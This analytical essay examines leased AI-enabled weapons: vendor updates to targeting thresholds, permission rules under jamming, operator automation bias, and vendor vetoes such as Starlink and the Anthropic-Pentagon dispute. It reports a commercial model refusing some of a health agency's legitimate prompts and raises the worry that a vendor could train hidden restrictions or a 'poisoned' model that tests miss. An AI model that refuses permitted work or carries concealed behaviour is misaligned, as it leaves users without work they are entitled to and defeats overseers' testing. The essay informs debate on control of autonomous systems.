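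What the weapon is permitted to do can change several times in one mission. Oktenli imagines a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, working within limits that a commander has approved. Jamming cuts its radio link, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly narrows its permissions and no longer uses its widest attack mode. Then the link briefly returns, or the sensors follow a target steadily for a few seconds. If full permission returns as soon as one reading passes its threshold, the weapon may attack based on a few seconds of good data. An enemy who knew this could use bursts of interference to influence when the weapon may fire. Near the threshold, the weapon might also switch back and forth between full and narrowed permissions, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

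He proposes narrowing a weapon's permission to attack immediately and restoring it slowly. Before restoring it, he would require good data that persists, confirmation from an independent source, a new human input, or some combination of these. The right rule would vary with the weapon, since a gun facing many incoming missiles cannot wait as long as a drone flying near civilians.

On a leased weapon, that waiting time is another setting in the vendor's software. To extend the constructed example, suppose one version requires thirty seconds of clean data before the drone may attack again. The next version requires only two, because clients complained that too many drones came home with their warheads unused. The target profile, the confidence threshold and the officer's orders are unchanged, but the drone now attacks in conditions where it used to hold back. The client would probably not notice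 in peacetime, because the difference appears only under jamming.

Oktenli therefore wants testers to plot the weapon's permission state while they jam and deceive it. By his account, the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), already tells testers to explore how systems behave when they fail or degrade, but measuring the permission state is not yet standard. He would also cancel a permission whenever the model version changes before the weapon acts. Under a lease, an officer's approval on Monday for a week of patrols could then expire if the vendor updated the recognition model on Wednesday. The client would need to track only the version number, which is far easier than detecting a change in behaviour.

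Oktenli addresses the objection that an enemy who knows jamming narrows the weapon's permissions will jam constantly to protect itself. He answers that leaving permissions wide would not defeat the jammer and would only let the weapon act on doubtful data. Planners can decide beforehand what a jammed weapon may still do, such as keep following a vehicle, relay data or return to a set area. His reasoning is sound, but under this approach some targets will escape, and a client losing a war may prefer the version that still attacks when jammed.

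In the extreme case, the weapon loses its link completely and nobody can correct it. Designers can have it return home, circle and wait, finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, or search for targets itself. A client can find out which rule applies by cutting the link on a test range, but would have to repeat the test after every update in case the rule had changed. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" that it says keeps targeting precise when communication fails. Wood and colleagues treat such modules as a way for people to plan for jamming, and expect mostly problems of reliability and predictability. That seems right as long as the module only completes an attack that an operator began. If a later version could switch to another vehicle after losing the first, the client would have a different kind of weapon under the same product name.

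The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, if they lost communications, must not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 version omits that sentence but has a more general rule that a weapon unable to complete an attack within the commander's limits on time, place and other conditions must break off or get further input from the operator. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a weapon intended to choose its own targets in any mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous and generally needs approval from senior officials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule as part of a legal framework for autonomous systems. Each mission would have a fixed area, period and set of target classes, and a weapon without a connection would lose its authority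 outside them.

### The comparison with ordinary guided weapons

One could fairly object that none of this is unique to leased or AI-based weapons. The designers of a heat-seeking missile decided which patterns of heat it would follow, and the pilot who fires it trusts their work. Wood and colleagues list weapons that already make the final choice of target within limits that people set in advance, including the Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, an American missile that can pick out a particular ship in a group. Few people would claim that Lockheed Martin, which makes the LRASM, decides to fire when a crew launches one. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon also covers missile interceptors and even landmines, some of which have existed for decades.

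The objection is strongest where a person picks the target. Directive 3000.09 describes crews launching "fire and forget" missiles in ways that make it likely that the seeker will find only the target they selected. A fault in the seeker will then usually cause a miss, or a hit on something close to that target. An autonomous weapon such as the Harpy finds its own target, so the maker's mistakes can lead it to a wider range of wrong targets. A fault in its signal library, for example, could send it to the wrong radar anywhere in its search area.

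Some target profiles are also easier for the client to inspect than others. A library of radar signals is a list, so the client's own specialists could check the entries if the vendor showed them. The profile of a model trained on images is stored in a very large number of numerical settings. Nobody can tell from reading those settings whether the model would mistake a van for a launcher, so the client has to infer the profile from tests.

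Tests of a weapon are useful only while its software stays the same, so frequent updates are a problem. A client that tests a guided missile before accepting it can keep relying on the results if the software does not change. Older weapons do receive updates, as when a radar-hunting drone needs new library entries because the enemy has brought in new radars, but these changes are occasional and easy to describe. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, once an update or retraining has changed a system's behaviour, the one that lawyers reviewed "is no longer the system in use". That would be an exaggeration for a patch that corrects the battery display, but it fits the constructed example, which could look just as routine to the client.

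| | Software stays as tested | Vendor updates it often |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks the object | Fire-and-forget missile. The maker's choices have a small effect, and the client can test for it. | Detection software with an approval screen. Alerts can change meaning between versions, and the operator may or may not catch the errors. |
| The weapon picks the object | Harpy with a fixed library. The maker's choices have a large effect, but one round of tests stays valid. | Autonomous weapon with a retrained model. The effect is large, and each update can alter it. |

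The concern about the right-hand column rests mostly on engineering reasoning. Mako and Oktenli both describe how updates or software rules could cause trouble, and neither reports a strike that went wrong because of a vendor's update. But such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because it would look like an operator's mistake.

American testing rules would catch some changes of this kind. Directive 3000.09 requires further tests after any change that follows initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The Pentagon's chief tester can order additional tests for each new "operating state" (a condition the system can be in), and possibly a retest of the whole system if the transitions between states have changed. A rewritten rule for regaining permission after jamming would probably trigger these additional tests. A lower confidence threshold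 adds no new state or transition, so it might receive only the general check, and whether that check would reveal a fall from 77% to 49% depends on which objects the testers use.

Under an American memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". The vendor's engineers are best placed to judge whether a new targeting threshold is material, but another review would delay their own company. A client state's lawyers face the same problem when deciding whether a modification triggers their duty to review the weapon.

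A weapon that kept learning during operations could change its targets without an update. Lundgren and Wood argue that such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing a military needs before it may field a weapon. If a client leased one, the vendor could not tell the client what the weapon currently treated as a target.

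## Is a soldier's approval enough to count as control?

A vendor can keep its promise of a human in the loop by giving a soldier of the client state an "approve" button, but the button alone does not give the soldier control of the strike. If the soldier sees only the software's conclusion, has a few seconds to react and expects trouble for refusing, then whoever wrote the target profile and set the threshold has already made most of the decision to fire.

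### What an approval needs

Scholars use the term "meaningful human control" to discuss when human involvement counts. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time, and says people must also understand how a system reaches its decisions and have effective ways to intervene. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports similar elements in earlier definitions: training and clear information, the means and time to intervene, reliability established by testing, and a framework of accountability. Applied to one soldier approving one strike, these ideas give four conditions.

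The soldier needs information about the target besides the software's classification. A red box labelled "rocket launcher, 0.83" around a lorry shows only that classification. Clear video, an intercepted radio signal or a patrol's report lets the soldier check it. The soldier also needs to know about the surroundings. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), a set of proposals by a former US deputy secretary of defense, would require anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to know enough about the target, the environment and the presence of non-combatants.

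The soldier also needs time to use that information. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who supervises several drones while flying. If the drones' software lists targets quickly and one is a mislabeled civilian aircraft, the pilot may miss the error. Staffing also affects how much time people have. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the targeting software Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Not all of the two thousand were checking targets, but the people who remain probably have less time for each target.

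An operator who understands the system's limits knows when to distrust it. One who knows that the model does badly in snow, or that the vendor retrained it last week, has a reason to check more carefully before approving.

Finally, the soldier needs a practical chance to refuse. A "reject" button isn't enough if the system counts no response as approval, or if commanders make soldiers explain every lost target but never a bad approval.

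### Two Patriot crews in 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

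A soldier made that decision, but the crew had only a symbol on the screen and a missing reply to go on. They were free to hold fire, but if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. They also had little reason to doubt the classification criteria, which the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry later judged too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.

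Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame and that the board's contributory factors included the failure of the Tornado's own identification equipment (Caplin, 2004). FlightGlobal (2004) also listed the Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. It reported that the battery was operating "in autonomous mode". The phrase seems to mean that the battery was working on its own, because the magazine connected it with the state of the communications equipment. It does not mean that the missile launched itself.

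In the same war, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and an established habit of relying on the automated settings helped the error go uncorrected. The habit matters because the individual operators had not invented it.

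Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and her co-authors say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement. Work blames the commanders for the overload and thinks that better automation might have prevented the attack. Operators are in control only if they can tell good advice from bad, so a high rate of refusals would no more prove control than a high rate of approvals.

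### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions more than their accuracy justifies. An operator may act on a wrong alert, or fail to act because no alert came. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people rely on AI too much or too little in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an adversary. Most then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance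 levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting of AI than no course at all.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

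Part of the gap may reflect skill. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, close to chance, while the cadets identified 77%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets were students answering a survey for course credit and were not under fire. The design also couldn't measure how often people failed to act when no alert came.

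Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public, and conclude that cadets are no less averse to good advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the 44.4% seems to include many cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. The cadet figure is based on 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine, one would expect about 524 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet's answer.

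*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result from a simulated drone experiment. In it, 135 people saw a quick series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was. A robot, which had described itself as fallible and stressed that the final decision was theirs, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Among those who reversed their identification, average confidence was 49 out of 100 before the robot spoke and 48 after they had changed their answer.

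People in the West Point task had something to check against, while those in the drone task had only a fading memory. That probably explains much of the gap between the two results, though the participants also differed. Holbrook's team did not intend the drone task to model real military target identification, but it resembles an approval in which the operator sees a blurred shape and a label, and learns only much later, if ever, whether the label was right.

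Advice can also affect how a soldier weighs harm to civilians when approving a strike. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, with 20 of the robot's 41 cadets and 10 of the human's 21 changing their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked the same question repeatedly.

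Experienced professionals may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their own, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. A trained crew has a stake, which is one reason to rely on its approval.

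However, a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen two hundred correct alerts has little reason to study the next one closely. If the vendor's product is rarely wrong, the client's soldiers may be least attentive when it does make a mistake.

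### When the vendor supplies the screen, the training and the figures

On a leased weapon, the soldier's ability to judge the machine may depend on the company that built it. The West Point experiment offers direct evidence of this. The researchers told cadets either that the aid had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still undergoing them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after the first description and 4.6% after the second. The researchers had set the advice to be right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the aids described as tested were not designed to be any more accurate. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, because soldiers ought to rely more on a system that engineers have tested more. But the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check, like the claims in a vendor's brochure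 or briefing.

Accurate figures can still mislead if they come from the wrong setting. The model in the threshold example performed well in a balanced test but poorly on a road full of civilians. The experiments have the same weakness. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), people on a simulated drone flight judged 50 objects per session, 20 of them targets, which is probably a far larger share than an operator would see over a real village.

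The interface also influences the operator's decision. In another simulated flight, described in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a marker turned red over an object that the AI classed as a target and blue over anything else. The experimenters varied the timing of the AI's advice because they expected participants to agree reflexively when it came instantly and hesitate when it came later. In a real weapon, the vendor's designers choose the colours and the timing. They also decide whether the screen shows the raw video before the label, which would let the operator form a view before seeing the AI's classification.

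Giving the soldier an explanation doesn't necessarily help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI read written reasons for its suggestions. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they switched 73.3% of the time, so the explanations persuaded them but did little to help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. People with experience of AI were better at telling them apart, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. A vendor might sincerely call adding written reasons to each alert a safety feature, but the reasons could make inexperienced operators easier to mislead.

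Training raises a similar difficulty, because the vendor's staff know the system best and also have an interest in the client using it. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even when the operator is unbiased. The client's commanders normally issue such procedures, but for a new leased system they may well copy them from the vendor's manual.

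| What the soldier needs | What the vendor may shape | What the client can do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | Camera view, labels, order of the alerts | Add intelligence from sources that the vendor does not run |
| Time | Number of alerts, countdowns, what happens if nobody answers | Cap the number of alerts per operator |
| Understanding of limits | Training course, manual, accuracy figures | Test each version on its own images |
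| A chance to refuse | Position of the "reject" button, whether the log treats refusals as faults | Slip false alerts into exercises and see who refuses them |

A client state would learn most about its own crews by planting false alerts in exercises. If operators approve nearly all of them, their approval adds little to the software's decision. The client should write the alerts itself, because the vendor would tend to plant the kinds of error it already knows about.

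### Judgement at activation

Approving each shot may be the wrong standard. Work argues that the chain of command makes the decision that matters when it activates a weapon for a lawful attack, with enough information and within set limits on place and time. He would then let the weapon detect, classify and attack targets without further human oversight. His example is a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which picks its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each attack would take 40 operators. He adds that this requirement could push commanders back towards unguided weapons, which may kill more civilians.

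Two American weapons show that people can exercise much of their control over a weapon by deciding where, and whether, to use it. The CAPTOR, introduced in 1979, was a mine that sat on the deep seabed and fired a torpedo at hostile submarines without anyone approving the shot. But it ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, was built to search about 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched those in its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially as the search area or duration grew.

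Activation also gives the commander time, which an operator at a screen often lacks. An officer planning tomorrow's patrol can spend hours studying the area, ask for more intelligence and narrow the search, while an operator facing a list of alerts may have seconds for each. A careful activation can therefore involve more human judgement than a hundred hurried approvals. Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected fighters, is a related case. Citing later press reporting, Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders made much of the decision before any operator saw a name.

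This reply is strong and seems right for a mine on an empty seabed, but for a leased weapon one of the four conditions is in doubt. Work requires the commander to have sufficient information about the system's expected performance, and under a lease much of that information comes from the vendor. The officer also has no particular object to look at when activating the weapon, and so cannot use the video to correct an over-optimistic performance figure. The reply holds where the client has run its own tests in conditions like those of the mission, and where the officer goes back to the test results after each software update. Without those tests, an officer who approves a patrol relies on the vendor in much the same way as an operator who approves an alert, and for more strikes at once.

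### Control or command

The argument over activation is partly about what "control" means. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. It became a central theme of the UN talks the next year, though states there now negotiate over "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed a theory of meaningful human control. On their account, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons for and against it, and if that process is their own. "Own" here refers to responsibility, not property. Even so, a state will struggle to call the process its own if it cannot find out why its leased weapon selects one vehicle over another.

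Hepworth, Assaad and their co-authors would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They object that control implies constant supervision, which gives an enemy a radio link to jam and removes the speed that made autonomy attractive. They would instead treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to do the job. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to Kate Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders write "advance control directives", modeled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

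Hepworth and colleagues imagine an unarmed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when told about it later. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as the sort of initiative one would want from a good human subordinate.

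The story works because a commander can forgive a detour. If a weapon lost its link, exceeded its limits and attacked, later approval could not undo the attack. A weapon's limits would therefore have to hold even when the link fails, which is closer to Devitt's directives than to the initiative in the story. Still, the proposal describes what an officer does when launching a radar-hunting drone for eight hours better than the word "control" does, and it rightly focuses on setting limits beforehand.

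For a leased weapon, the more serious problem is how the order reaches the machine. Hepworth and colleagues accept that someone must translate the commander's intent into a form that software can act on, and that this takes close coordination between designers and military users. They also write that designers build a machine with the perspectives and values of its "originating nation", which for a leased weapon is usually the vendor's. An officer of the client state could order a drone to attack launchers and to "avoid risk to civilians", but the vendor's engineers would already have set the level of risk at which the software holds fire.

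## Can the vendor or its government stop the client from firing?

An officer of the client state can hold full release authority and still be unable to fire the weapon because someone outside the chain of command can block it. This power is a veto and does not include release authority. A company that disables a leased drone prevents it from launching a missile, but it can't make the client launch one.

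### Four kinds of veto

A technical veto lets the vendor prevent the weapon itself from firing. The software may need a licence key that the vendor renews every few months, or it may contain a geofence, a boundary outside which the weapon won't arm. The vendor may also be able to shut the system down remotely. If the targeting software runs in the cloud, on servers that the vendor controls, the vendor can close the client's account.

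A logistic veto means withholding something the weapon needs, such as spare parts, technicians or mission data (the files on enemy radars and routes that modern aircraft load before a flight). A contractual veto is a promise by the client not to use the weapon in certain ways. A governmental veto belongs to the vendor's home state, which can refuse an export licence, attach conditions to it, check how the client uses the weapon (end-use monitoring), or order the vendor to stop its support.

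| Veto | How quickly it works | Can it stop one particular strike? | What the client can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Seconds if the weapon is connected, otherwise on a preset date or at a preset boundary | Yes, if the vendor knows of the strike or has excluded the area | Hold its own keys and run the software on its own computers |
| Logistic | Days to months | Rarely | Stockpile parts and train its own mechanics |
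| Contractual | No physical effect | Only if the client keeps its promise | Negotiate, or choose another supplier |
| Governmental | Days to years | Rarely, since it usually covers a type of use or a region | Buy from several home states |

Remote shutdown, the veto that people fear most, works least well against the weapons they usually have in mind. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments and oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link after launch, so software that works only through the cloud can't run one. By the same reasoning, a vendor can't switch off a drone that has no data link. It would have to act before launch, or rely on an expiry date or a geofence already stored on board.

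### French Reapers

In 2013 France ordered its first MQ-9 Reapers, remotely piloted drones made by the American company General Atomics, and it began flying them from Niger early the next year. At first American contractors handled take-off and landing, and France needed Washington's approval to move the aircraft out of the Sahel. The French state owned these drones, so its dependence on the United States came from the terms of supply and from a shortage of trained French crews.

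The contractors had a logistic veto. A crew near the runway usually controls a Reaper during take-off and landing, and another crew flies the mission in between. By refusing to work, the contractors could have kept the aircraft on the ground, but they could not have called off an attack once a French crew had control. Training French crews for take-off and landing removed this veto. It did not affect the American approvals, which were a governmental veto over where France could use its own aircraft.

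These constraints were real, but the French Reapers carried no weapons until December 2019. Before then, a US refusal could have deprived France of surveillance but could not have blocked a drone strike. The fear was that Washington might one day forbid a French operation it disliked. There is no well-known case of it stopping a particular French drone strike. The United States did make Italy wait several years before agreeing, in November 2015, to sell it the equipment to arm its Reapers.

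### The F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it for about a week. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35, the American fighter that many of their countries had ordered. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted Denmark's choice of the F-35 and could imagine the United States using the aircraft as leverage over Greenland. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no kill switch.

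Nobody has publicly shown that the aircraft has a kill switch. The denial that one exists isn't proof, because client states can't inspect all of the aircraft's code. But it would be strange for the vendor to build one, since an enemy who found it could ground the American fleet as well, and its discovery would ruin later sales.

F-35 users have a well-documented dependence on a shared international pool of spare parts and a logistics network run from the United States. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, some with staff from partner countries, prepare the mission data that helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Washington cut off this support, the jets could still take off and fire the next morning. Over the following weeks and months, more of them would wait for parts, and their data on enemy air defences would go out of date. A client could keep fighting through a short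 dispute and would have warning of a long one, neither of which a kill switch would allow.

### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

Ukrainian forces use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate and to steer some of their drones. In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. He later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk confirmed the refusal and said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.

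Here a vendor's decision stopped an attack that a state had already launched. Musk exercised this technical veto by leaving a boundary unchanged. The drones failed because they needed the link for steering. A sea drone that could find a ship by itself might have continued the attack.

Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, the company withdrew a service that soldiers were relying on in the middle of a battle, which is much harder to plan for than a fixed boundary on coverage. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, did say publicly in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

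### Anthropic's two restrictions

The best-documented argument over a vendor's veto concerns licensed software rather than a leased weapon. It is between Anthropic, an American artificial-intelligence company, and its customer, the US Department of Defense. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write, analyse and carry out tasks. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

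The fullest record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a version built for national security work. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

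In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

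He also described two possible penalties. The department might label Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to declare the company essential and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal label came in early March.

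### What each side meant by a veto

The department argued that a contractor may not add to the limits the law sets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that the restrictions would give Anthropic an "operational veto". He also warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

Michael's most concrete complaint concerned a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over the operational decision chain beyond the usage policy itself. Both can be true, because Anthropic may have meant the call as a concession that allowed exceptions to its ban,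 but a commander in the middle of an operation would still have to wait for the company's approval.

Amodei's practical reason for the restrictions was that, in Anthropic's own testing, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His moral reasons mainly concerned surveillance, which he thought AI had made possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. He accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

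The distinction between usage areas and operations works for most purposes, because a commander can plan around a ban on a whole category of use if it is known before the contract starts. It works less well when the category is vague. Horowitz complained to Schneider that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons". A commander would need to know whether the phrase covered the Harpy, or a drone that finishes its attack alone when jamming cuts the link. If only the vendor can answer, the ban starts to resemble the case-by-case approval that Amodei disclaimed.

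Horowitz thought Anthropic was probably right that language models are unfit to run autonomous weapons. He gave this as the reason the Pentagon, as far as he knew, wasn't asking for language models to run them. By his account, the two sides fell out over something the Pentagon hadn't requested.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The court record is clearer on this than public sources are for any of the weapons described earlier. After Anthropic supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" it or read the department's prompts. The government version had a monitoring tool that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them and the tool could not intervene. The restriction on autonomous warfare was therefore only a contractual veto, since the company had no technical means to enforce it or learn of a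 breach.

The government's case changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and the government's lawyers then argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" one. The department did have a defence against that, because Anthropic can't patch a deployed model and has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use without Anthropic's supervision. A client that leases a weapon with frequent updates would probably not have the same protection.

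A vendor can build a veto into a model during training, and tests may not catch it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice, but the model refused without anyone at the company intervening. A targeting model could similarly be trained to hold fire near anything resembling a hospital, and it would keep doing so with no link to the vendor.

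### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. The California case concerned a statute that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the statute is aimed at covert acts, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent to Amodei the day after the label was finalised, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor.

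The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, during the U.S. war with Iran, the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

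On 25 September the judges upheld the label by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. They found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised. The statute in this case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. Citing Anthropic's petition, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read those words to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

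That reading is very broad. Every maker of a guided weapon arranges how it operates, and many build in limits, such as a minimum range or a mechanism that prevents arming near the launcher. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way does not pose the sort of risk that the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her view seems better for restrictions that the customer knew about when it signed. The majority has a stronger point about restrictions inside the model, which a customer can't learn from the contract and may discover only when a task fails.

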